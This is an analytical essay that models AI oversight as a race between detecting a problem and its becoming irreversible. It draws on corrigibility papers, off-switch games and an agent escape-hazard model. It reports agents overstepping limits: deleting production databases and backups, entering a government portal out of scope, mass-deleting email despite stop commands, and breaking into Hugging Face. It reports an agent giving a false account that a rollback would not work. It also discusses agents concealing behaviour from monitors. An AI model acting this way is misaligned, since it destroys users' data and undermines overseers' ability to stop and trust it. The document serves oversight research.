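# Competing-risks models of when an AI problem is detected and when it becomes irreversible

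## What a correction right is and why its worth depends on timing

A competing-risks model describes a situation in which several events are possible and the first to happen determines the outcome. Medical statisticians use such models for patients who may relapse or may die of something else first. The same mathematics fits the oversight of AI systems. Once a problem begins, either the people in charge notice and correct it, or the damage reaches a stage where correction no longer helps.

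A correction right is the overseers' ability to stop, change or roll back an AI system without the system resisting. They usually have some means of doing this, such as ending a process, revoking a password, retraining a model or restoring an earlier version. How much the right is worth depends on how soon they use it.

### Corrigibility, non-resistance and self-reporting

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the idea that an AI system should accept correction. They observed that programmers who find a bug in today's software can stop the program and modify it, but that a sufficiently capable system might prevent this. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so by default it has a reason to avoid shutdown. They called an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of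 outside correction" and set four minimum demands. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers that they are broken. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it builds.

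This list mixes two properties, and in practice a system can have one without the other. A non-resistant system does not obstruct correction, but does nothing to bring problems to light. A self-reporting system tells its overseers about problems, including its own faults. Toleration is non-resistance, and the duty to notify programmers of a broken button is a narrow form of self-reporting. None of the four demands clearly requires a system to report that its ordinary work has gone wrong.

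Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw this distinction more sharply by defining obedience and vigilance separately. An obedient system shuts down whenever the human asks, and a vigilant human asks whenever, on the information available, letting the system continue is worse than stopping it. They also require caution, which rules out systems that make themselves so indispensable that switching them off does harm. They prove that a system that is obedient and cautious and also ensures the human's vigilance cannot leave the human worse off on average. Without vigilance the proof fails, because an obedient system will carry on with a harmful plan until someone asks it to stop. A human who knows nothing can still be vigilant by demanding shutdown every time, but then the system is useless. Better information lets the human stay vigilant while interrupting less often.

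Rewarding honesty does not ensure that a system reports a problem either. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives truthfulness its own term in the system's objective, separate from deference to the human. This term rewards the system when every message it sends is true, so a system that stays silent also earns the full reward. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so a system can meet the shutdown criteria and still do net harm, and a beneficial system can violate them.

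### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the value of deferring to a human. In the game, a robot is considering an action that would bring a human some benefit U, which may be negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of U, while the human knows it. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can bypass the human and act at once, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed, for U, or press the off switch, for zero.

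Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 6 on average, because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. That is 4 more than acting at once, because the human's veto removes an expected loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value to a decision-maker, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive.

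The result holds only if the human chooses well. If the human in the example flips a coin, waiting yields 1 and the robot does better to act. The paper's own illustration is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) challenges a different assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes this game.) The theorem requires the robot's beliefs about human values to be right, yet people want a shutdown button precisely for the occasions when their other assurances have failed. That is a serious objection to using the game to build systems that accept shutdown. It matters less for valuing a correction right, which assumes that the system won't resist, though the value still depends heavily on what the human knows.

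*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumption that the human sees everything. In one of its examples, an assistant has code to delete files on a human's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the operating system is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, for −5, and running 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, for −1. Running nothing is worth 0.

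If the assistant always waits, a human on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses, while a human on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 7/4, the highest that any pair of policies achieves. So under the best policies the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it fully shares the human's interests and the human is perfectly rational.

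A half-informed human's veto still has value. An assistant that never consults the human can get at most 1/2, and even always waiting for the human doubles that. The veto is worth less than it could be because the human refuses good code along with bad. If the assistant told the human which kind of code it had, always waiting would yield 2, more than any policy can yield without that message. Garber and colleagues prove in general that a human who learns everything the assistant has observed can safely have the last word.

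### The missing clock

Neither game models delay, since the human answers the robot's proposal before anything has happened. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that their agents interact for a single time-step and that human feedback has no cost. In the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The model doesn't include how long the programmers take to find out that they should press the button. Nayebi extends the analysis to many rounds, but the guarantee concerns how likely the system is to violate a safety property and doesn't account for the human's delay in noticing a violation.

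Deployed agents often act before anyone can correct them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents by how the interaction between people and AI agents broke down. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later steps or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but people had no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, an attempted stop or handover did not restore human control, and in 42, the people affected could not get the damage repaired. One incident can fall into several categories, and the counts cover only what people reported, so they are weak evidence of how common each failure is. The 152 unnoticed errors were all detected eventually, because an error that nobody ever noticed could not enter a public database.

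The delays vary widely. In one of these incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, far too quickly for any human reviewer to intervene. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) records that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026 and that the developer detected this on 11 August, 54 days later. Whether 54 days is too long depends on what an unauthorised visit can lead to in that time.

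Noticing a problem is also only part of correcting it. In another case from Wang and colleagues, an alignment director at Meta saw at once that an agent had started mass-deleting her email. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and by the time she reached her computer and killed the process, more than 200 messages were permanently gone.

Non-resistance is useless when overseers see a problem too late to correct it, and never seeing it is the extreme case. A slow overseer may still manage a problem that takes a year to become irreversible, while a fast one may fail against a problem that takes seconds. Writers on AI governance have mostly described problems that become irreversible quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work on agents that take consequential and irreversible actions, and *From Language Models to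 World-Acting Systems* (2026) remarks that when an agent asks after such an action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". For slower problems, we need a way to compare two uncertain times, when the problem is detected and when it becomes irreversible.

### The statistics of waiting times

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. It centers on the survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), which is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The name comes from medicine and can mislead here. When the event is detection, survival is undesirable because it means nobody has noticed the problem yet.

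The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment if it has not happened already. If the hazard of detection is 0.1 per day, a problem still hidden this morning has a little under a 10 percent chance of being detected within a day. When the hazard is a constant λ, the waiting time follows the exponential distribution, with S(t) = e^(−λt) and a mean of 1/λ. This distribution is memoryless, which means that someone is as likely to find a month-old problem that is still hidden tomorrow as one that began today.

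That is a strong assumption, and it has already caused problems in work on AI agents. As Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant hazard of failing per minute of the time a human would need for the task, which gives each agent a "half-life". Later curve-fitting seemed to show that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same shape. The riskiest tasks tend to fail first, which lowers the average hazard among the tasks that remain. Detection records can be misread in the same way. If some problems are obvious and others subtle, the pooled hazard of detection will fall over time even if it is constant for each problem.

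With two possible events, each has its own hazard, and *Competing risks and the clinical community* likens these to forces pulling a patient out of the initial state towards one outcome or the other. The cumulative incidence of an event is the probability that it has happened first, by a given time. If detection has constant hazard λ and the point of no return has constant hazard μ, and the two times are independent, the cumulative incidence of detection is

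λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t)).

The table is based on illustrative mean times of 10 days to detection and 30 days to the point of no return, and on the assumption that correction takes effect as soon as someone detects the problem.

| Days since the problem began | Noticed by then, in time or not | Noticed before the point of no return | Point of no return came first | Neither has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
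| 1 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 39.3% | 36.5% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 55.2% | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 86.5% | 69.8% | 23.3% | 6.9% |
| 30 | 95.0% | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.8% |

By day 30 the overseers have detected about 95 percent of problems, but only 73.6 percent while they could still be corrected. The difference, about 21 percent of all problems, was detected too late. An oversight team that reported only its detection rate would therefore look much more effective than it is. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* draws the same distinction for patients, between the failure probability from an ordinary survival curve and the probability that an event occurs before any competing event.

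Real records are incomplete. Statisticians call a time censored when they know only that it exceeds some value. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded the step at which each agent made a claim that ended its run. The times are censored for agents that had made no such claim by step 20, when the experiment stopped. Excluding these agents would bias the result because they are the slowest.

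Successful correction censors the data on when problems become irreversible. If overseers fix a problem on day 6, nobody will learn whether it would have become irreversible on day 7 or day 70. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* similarly notes that a patient who dies of a relapse cannot later die of a competing cause, so the second time is never observed and the data cannot show whether the two times are independent. Overseers are slightly better placed, because discovering a problem after it has become irreversible can reveal both times. Still, records allow only a partial check of the table's assumption that the times are independent.

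### Few precedents in work on AI

A full model of this race needs hazards from survival analysis, inspection theory from reliability engineering, rules for when to stop from optimal stopping, and methods for handling many deployments in a row from bandit theory (the study of learning by repeated trial). There are few direct precedents in work on AI. The earlier hazard studies of agents' step-by-step behaviour that Bouke reviews each followed a single kind of event. Bouke's model includes three competing events (finishing a task, stopping safely and escaping the permitted scope), but it does not model when a problem becomes irreversible.

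In finance, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) relies on another closely related result, a theorem that neither reviewing an agent's actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. The theorem classifies harm as reversible or irreversible from the outset. But many harms are reversible at first and become irreversible later, and for those, review can substitute for prevention if it comes early enough.

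## Defining the events and the time scale

To work out how early a problem must be detected, a modeller first has to define when it starts, when it counts as corrected, when it becomes irreversible, and which time scale to use. Careless choices can lead the modeller to misjudge whether a problem is recoverable.

### When a problem begins

Often, more than one event could count as a problem's onset. A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and stored its data with the cloud provider Railway, deleted a production database in nine seconds. According to Railway's write-up of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account, and used the token to send the deletion command. The onset could be that command or the earlier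 creation of the token, which allowed far more access than the work required. Overseers had seconds to act after the command, but possibly much longer after the token was created.

The best onset depends on which safeguard the modeller wants to value. The command is the natural onset for judging a kill switch, and the token for judging an audit of permissions. Either way, the modeller must measure detection and the point of no return from the same moment. Moving that moment back by a day adds a day to both times and leaves their order unchanged, but measuring them from different moments can reverse their order.

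Some published measures start timing late. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026), a study of AI models in future mobile networks, starts its intervention window when a disturbance becomes detectable. This suits a comparison of detectors, but it leaves out any earlier period when damage was building up undetectably. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) defines "time to usable understanding" as starting when an incident begins, but also describes it as the time between detection and understanding. The two definitions agree in its 348 trials because each trial began with the symptoms already visible, but they could differ by weeks in a real deployment.

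### From detection to correction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. The detection time D covers the first step and the response lag R covers the rest, so the correction time is C = D + R. Intervening can be slow even after everyone agrees to do it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) attributes such delays to technical testing and deployment cycles and to organisational approval processes.

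D ends when the overseers recognise the problem, which may be later than the first alert. Suppose a monitor raises an alert on day 4, an analyst confirms it on day 6, engineers find the cause on day 7, a manager approves a shutdown on day 9, and the shutdown takes effect on day 10. Then D is 6 days, R is 4 and C is 10. If the point of no return fell on day 8, the overseers recognised the problem two days before it became irreversible, but the shutdown took effect two days too late. If the log recorded only the alert, a reader would think the overseers had four days to respond instead of two.

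The stages can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands it, which reduces R to almost nothing. Partial corrections are harder to classify. Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing a dangerous system from eliminating the threat in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, and warns that lifting containment too early recreates the original danger. Containment can count as correction only while it stays in place and halts progress towards the point of no return.

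Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) present an older checklist of many of the same factors in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They argue that timely intervention depends on the delay before a system's outputs take effect, how observable the system is, how much attention people pay to it, and how easily they can correct it. Observability and attention mostly determine D, and correctability determines R. The delay is the nearest equivalent of N, the time to the point of no return, but a significant effect can still be reversible. Williams and Yampolskiy score observability and correctability from 0 to 5. These scores can rank systems, but a competing-risks model needs times measured in hours or days.

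### What "no return" means

A point of no return is always relative to a particular loss. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or system responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. These conditions can lapse at different times, and the point of no return, N, is when the first one lapses. If an agent overwrites a file, exact restoration remains possible until the backup expires, the user loses write access or a customer reads the new version, whichever happens first.

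That standard is often stricter than necessary. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action reaches an acceptable result at a bounded cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. These classes describe an action when the agent takes it, but for the race we also need to know when the action moves to a worse class.

We also need to set a limit on the cost of correction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Correction can become extremely costly long before it becomes impossible, so this definition allows two points of no return. A modeller can resolve this by stating the highest acceptable cost and setting N at the first moment when every remedy would cost more.

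How hard it is to reverse an agent's action depends on the action's consequences as well as the commands involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a software release. Similarly, cancelling an agent's action does not remove data that someone has already copied. Restoring an old state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after a colleague had edited it, they erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions preserved the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but when both edits changed the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged. So each legitimate change made after onset can make restoration harder, even while the backup remains intact.

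An action's name also doesn't show whether people can undo it. In the same study, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Sufi also reviewed a sample of the pair's draft classifications, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with only 75 of 148. The disagreements were partly about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. A modeller has to decide both questions before recording any times.

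### Three test cases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, a modeller's conclusions depend heavily on the choice of onset. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* describes how Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 in 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and copies spread. If the loss is that outsiders hold the weights, N is the time of the first download, so the deletion came too late even though it worked as intended. A modeller who starts the clock at publication will conclude that a right to withdraw the model did very little to prevent the loss. Starting at the missed test adds the period before release, when a routine check could have prevented it.

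For a deleted or corrupted database, the backup policy can fix N in advance. Replit, a coding platform, keeps 7 days of history for production databases on one plan and 28 days on others, according to its *Data recovery* page. If an agent silently corrupts records, a customer on the cheaper 7-day plan has 7 days to notice and restore a clean version. Moving down to that plan shortens the window, so corruption that began ten days before the change would pass its point of no return on the day of the change.

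Scheduled backups make the limit slightly random. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days and weekly backups for 27 days, according to its *Backups* page. The last clean daily backup may be up to a day old when the corruption begins, so N is between 5 and 6 days. For weekly backups, N is between 20 and 27 days, but restoring one may discard up to a week of good work from before the corruption, along with everything since.

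Gradual dependence on a system is the hardest case, because no single event marks its beginning or end. Gruetzemacher counts dependence as a form of accidental loss of control when people lose the skills to manage without AI or can no longer collectively decide to switch it off. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a smaller version, in which operators who rely on automation become less able to take over when it fails. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it.

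One way to measure this is to compare how long an organisation would need to resume the work without the system with how long it can survive while the work is interrupted. For example, a hospital pharmacy might be able to manage for two days without its ordering software. At first, the staff could return to paper in an hour. Three years later, after most of them had left, it would take three weeks. Onset is the day the software took over the work, and the point of no return, N, is the day the changeover time passed two days. Regular drills could show roughly when that happened. If the changeover took one day in January and four in July, N fell between the two drills. The point of no return therefore depends on the response lag, because the growing lag makes the dependence irreversible.

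### When "irreversible" losses are reversed

The PocketOS deletion initially looked final. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), the provider, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, but then restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion command ran immediately "with no way to undo it" and, in the same post, that Railway recovered the database. These statements can both be true because the customer could not undo the deletion but Railway could. The command also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway has since introduced a 48-hour delay before such deletions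 become final.

A similar mistake followed an earlier deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent deleted data from a production database and then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually.

If an analyst had recorded N as nine seconds for PocketOS, correction would have looked hopeless. The recovery shows only that N was longer than the time Railway took to restore the data, so the observation is censored. The 30-hour outage needs its own entry because nobody could give customers that time back. A recovery like this means the modeller has set N too early. N is too late if a correction seems to arrive in time but does not prevent the loss. The deletion of WizardLM 2 would have been an example if the modeller had placed N at widespread use instead of the first download.

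A long wait without recovery doesn't prove that a problem is irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who measures failure to recover by a certain date should report exactly that, and that calling the failure irreversible requires explaining why no realistic route to recovery remains. "Not restored by day 90" is a usable observation, but it doesn't by itself support recording the outcome as "irreversible."

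### Calendar days, attempts and tokens

A hazard is a rate per unit of something, such as an hour or a tool use. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of breaking out of its permitted scope each time it uses a tool, and nothing else ends its run. Its chance of breaking out within an hour is 18 percent if it uses tools 20 times an hour and 87 percent if it uses them 200 times. Comparing one agent's hazard per tool use with another's hazard per hour is therefore meaningless without knowing how fast each works. The study of 6G networks reported its results in control steps because its simulator did not assign a physical duration to a step. Bouke found 17 different units in use across evaluations of AI agents.

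Attempts are a natural unit for an agent's behaviour. Tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, track computing effort more closely, but an agent can spend the same number of tokens thinking about one deletion or carrying out many. Overseers mostly work in calendar time, as do backup policies. The model compares the time of detection with the time of irreversibility, so both must be measured on the same scale, and calendar time is usually the better choice. The modeller then needs a record of the agent's pace to convert hazards per attempt into hazards per day. Even if the hazard per attempt is constant, the hazard per day will vary if the agent works in bursts.

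The conversion matters because agents can speed up while their overseers do not. In the earlier example, with means of 10 days to detection and 30 days to the point of no return, overseers correct 75 percent of problems in time. If the agent works twice as fast and the damage depends on how much it does, the mean time to the point of no return falls to 15 days and the share corrected in time falls to 60 percent, even though each action is no more dangerous than before. If a backup's expiry date set the point of no return, the faster pace would not change the share corrected in time.

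### Bouke's competing-hazards model

Bouke's 2026 model fully specifies its events and measures time in attempts, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a budget of K. A run ends in completion when the agent finishes its task within the permitted scope, in a safe stop when the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human and does nothing further, and in escape when one of the agent's actions has an effect outside the permitted scope. Otherwise the run continues, even if the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt that the environment blocks. Bouke treats runs still going after K attempts as censored.

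If a run reaches attempt t, it ends there in completion with probability s, in a safe stop with probability g, or in escape with probability e. These probabilities may change with t. If a monitor can also end the run, it does so at that attempt with probability d. The total hazard is h = s + g + e + d.

Bouke splits the escape hazard into two factors:

e = a × b.

The attempt disposition a is the probability that the agent tries something out of scope, and the boundary yield b is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. If an agent tries something out of scope one time in ten and the boundary fails to stop one such attempt in ten, their product is e = 0.01. Halving either factor halves the hazard. Training and instructions mainly affect a, while isolation and permissions mainly affect b. But Bouke cautions that the two factors don't cleanly separate the agent from its environment,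 because the agent's attempts depend on what the environment offers, and b depends on which attempt the agent chooses.

The safe-stop hazard also needs a careful definition, because it depends on the surrounding software as well as the model's disposition to stop. In one incident that Bouke reviews, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. It was plainly disposed to stop, but its safe-stop hazard was zero because the test software never carried out the request.

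The cumulative incidence of escape within K attempts is

F(K) = Σ e_t × (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_(t−1)), summed from t = 1 to K.

Each term is the probability that the run survives the first t − 1 attempts and then escapes on attempt t. If the hazards are constant, the sum simplifies to

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K],

which is the step-by-step counterpart of the formula for two exponential times. As the budget grows, F(K) approaches e/h, the share of the total hazard that comes from escape. If the task is impossible, s is zero and the long-run share becomes e/(e + g + d). With e = 0.01, g = 0.03 and no monitor, a quarter of runs eventually escape. Adding a monitor with d = 0.06 reduces that to a tenth.

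The long-run share is not enough to compare agents on a finite budget. Bouke considers two agents that are each as likely to escape as to complete the task on any attempt, with no safe stops and no monitor. Both hazards are 0.01 for one agent and 0.10 for the other.

| Attempts allowed | Escaped, hazards of 0.01 | Escaped, hazards of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 44.6% |
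| 50 | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| No limit | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Bouke gives the probabilities at ten attempts as 0.092 and 0.446. The ratio of the hazards is the same for both agents, but the second agent's runs end much sooner. Anyone reporting such a ratio should therefore also report the total hazard or the budget.

The formula can also be turned around to find the largest budget that keeps the probability of escape at or below a tolerance ε:

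K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

With a tolerance of 5 percent, the slower agent can be allowed five attempts. The faster one can be allowed none, since its first attempt carries a 10 percent risk. If the tolerance is at least e/h, the risk stays within it for any finite budget. The calculation assumes that the hazards don't depend on the budget, which may fail if an agent knows how many attempts it has left.

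Pooling the attempts of several agents also gives the wrong answer. There is a 62 percent chance that at least one of ten independent copies of the slower agent escapes if each has ten attempts, but a single agent with 100 attempts has a 43 percent chance of escaping. The single agent's run ends for good when it completes its task, whereas the other copies continue when one finishes. If the copies are not independent, Bouke's bounds allow the chance that at least one escapes to be anywhere from 9 to 91 percent.

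A monitor enters the model only if it can stop the run. One that only records what happens leaves every hazard unchanged, however accurate it is. If the agent conceals its behavior from a monitor that can stop the run, d falls and more runs escape. Concealment from a monitor that only records makes the records understate a and e. If a person reads the monitor's alerts and can shut the agent down, the monitor contributes to correction, but only once that person's action takes effect.

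### Escape is not the point of no return

A run in Bouke's model ends when the agent escapes, but for overseers the race between detection and irreversibility often begins there. When the OpenAI agent entered the Australian statistics portal, the escape was the onset, and the detection time was the 54 days before the developer noticed. Bouke's proposed reporting standard has a field for detection or recovery after an escape, but the model includes neither. The model also does not represent an agent that escapes and then stops on its own, as one Anthropic research model did after identifying the computer it had compromised as unrelated to its task.

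The two events can coincide, for example when the escape consists of sending confidential data to strangers. A point of no return can also occur without an escape, for example when an agent with permission to delete old files deletes the only copy of something important.

When escape is the onset, the two models can be combined by multiplying the probability of escape by the probability that overseers fail to correct it in time. The slower agent escapes within ten attempts with probability 0.0915. If overseers correct 75 percent of escapes in time, regardless of which attempt caused them, the probability of an escape that passes the point of no return is 0.0915 × 0.25, or about 2.3 percent. Halving the boundary yield would reduce this to about 1.2 percent. Halving the mean detection time to 5 days would reduce it to about 1.3 percent, because overseers would correct 86 percent of escapes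 in time.

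## Calculating what the right is worth

After defining the events and putting them on one time scale, a modeller can value the right in two steps. The first is to find the win probability W, the probability that correction takes effect before the point of no return. The second is to combine W with the size of the loss, the chance that the fix works and the harm caused by mistakes.

### The probability of correcting in time

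Security engineers have long used a version of this race with fixed times. The security writer Schwartau calls for P > D + R, where P is how long a protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to respond. In one of Schwartau's examples, a jeweller's alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, so glass that held for three minutes would protect the shop, but a window that robbers can smash at once does not. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses the same three times to build a game between an attacker and a defender. Its protection time corresponds to N, the time to the point of no return.

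When the times are random, the inequality holds only with some probability. To find it, divide the time after onset into short intervals. The chance that correction takes effect in the interval around time t is f(t)dt, where f is the probability density of the correction time C. That correction is early enough only if the point of no return has not yet come, which has probability S(t), the survival function of N. If the two times are independent, the chance of both is the product, and adding up the intervals gives

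W = ∫ f(t) × S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

Only the multiplication requires independence, but its result depends heavily on that assumption. If the problems that are hardest to notice also become irreversible fastest, the product overstates W.

Reliability engineers call the same quantity stress-strength reliability, the probability that a component's strength exceeds the stress on it. *Shiha Distribution* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the density of strength by the probability that stress is lower, then integrating. In the oversight race, this means multiplying the probability density of a problem becoming irreversible at each moment by the probability that correction has already happened. Integrating over the time of correction instead gives the same answer.

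With constant hazards, λ for correction and μ for the point of no return, the calculation is short:

W = ∫ λe^(−λt) × e^(−μt) dt = λ/(λ + μ).

This equals the mean of N divided by the sum of the two means, which is the form that *Estimating of P(Y&lt;X) in the Exponential case Based on Censored Samples* (2008) uses. In the running example, with no response lag, W = 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75. Only the ratio of the means matters, so means of 10 and 30 minutes also give 0.75. Other distributions with the same means can give a very different W.

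Test runs can also give a direct estimate of W if someone has marked the step at which each agent went wrong. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) uses marked coding-agent runs generated from real security incidents. It multiplies a detector's recall, the share of rogue runs it flags, by its early intervention rate, the share of flagged runs in which the alert comes within three steps of the first rogue step. A filter with 847 rules flagged 86 percent of the rogue runs, but only 23 percent of those alerts fell within the window, about as many as random timing would produce, so the product is roughly 0.20. Most of the filter's alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, so stopping the agent then would have been a mistaken correction. The three-step window is based on how quickly an operator can typically halt an agent, so 0.20 equals W only if the damage becomes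 irreversible when that window closes.

### The effect of response lag

Suppose that overseers always need r days to act once they recognise a problem. They now win only if the problem is still reversible r days after detection. When N is exponential, the chance that it stays reversible for those extra days is e^(−μr), however long detection took, so

W = e^(−μr) × λ/(λ + μ).

A five-day lag multiplies W by e^(−5/30), or 0.846, lowering it from 0.75 in the base case to 0.635. If the lag varies but still averages five days, the loss is slightly smaller. For example, W is 0.643 if the lag is exponentially distributed.

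The table compares ways to improve on 0.635.

| Change | Win probability |
|---|---|
| None (mean detection 10 days, lag 5 days, mean time to no return 30 days) | 0.635 |
| Halve the lag to 2.5 days | 0.690 |
| Halve the mean detection time to 5 days | 0.726 |
| Remove the lag | 0.750 |
| Double the mean time to no return to 60 days | 0.789 |

Doubling the time to no return helps most because it has the same effect as halving both the detection time and the lag. In practice, this might mean keeping backups for longer or delaying deletions. Removing the lag helps more than halving the detection time only when the lag exceeds about four days, as it does here. Even if overseers recognised every problem instantly, W could be no higher than 0.846 with a five-day lag, or 0.368 with a 30-day lag.

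Nuclear security analysts made this kind of comparison on pocket calculators in the 1970s, using a method called EASI. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, which describes a later version for personal computers, defines the output as the probability that guards arrive before intruders finish their task. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an example in which a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground and breaks through two locked doors. A camera has a 30 percent chance of spotting the saboteur, who at that point needs another 7.6 minutes on average to finish. Sensors at the two doors each have a 97 percent chance of detection, but by then the saboteur needs only 3.6 minutes at the first door and 0.1 minutes at the second. The guards need about 4 minutes to arrive, and one alarm in ten fails to reach them.

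At least one alarm gets through in about 99 percent of such attempts, but the guards arrive in time in only 35 percent. They would arrive in time in 75 percent if the camera's detection probability were raised to 80 percent, and in 91 percent if the response time were instead halved to 2 minutes. Faster response helps more than better detection in this building because the first door already has a good sensor, and the guards can use its alarm only if they respond faster.

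Some of the lag comes from deciding whether to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to suspicious activity, which responders traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the first revocations of the affected credentials to 19 July, 22 days after the alert. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and taken administrator control of several computer clusters there in under 13 hours. With a 22-day lag, W in the running example would fall to 0.36, and no improvement in detection could raise it above 0.48.

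### From the win probability to a value

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* calculates the expected harm from an agent's action by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how widely the harm spreads. That product gives the amount at stake, but contains no time variable. Adding the race gives the value of the right over some period, such as a year, compared with having no right:

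V = p × W × q × (L − H) − M.

Here p is the probability that a problem begins, L is the total loss if nobody corrects it, and q is the chance that a timely fix works. H is the average harm already done when a timely correction takes effect, and M is the expected cost of mistaken corrections. The formula includes H only because L counts all the harm from an uncorrected problem, including harm that even the earliest correction could not prevent. The formula leaves out the value of corrections made after the point of no return. These can still limit further damage, and a modeller who cares about that would need to add it separately.

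Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its purchasing. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a serious problem begins. If the problem is never corrected, it costs $1 million in total, regardless of when it becomes irreversible. Each day before correction accounts for $5,000 of that total. A timely fix works nine times in ten. The overseers also shut the agent down by mistake twice a year, which costs $10,000 each time.

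In the base case, the problems that overseers correct in time last 7.5 days on average. This is less than the mean detection time of 10 days because slow detections are more likely to lose the race. H is therefore $37,500, and the right is worth

0.1 × 0.75 × 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $37,500) − $20,000 ≈ $45,000 a year.

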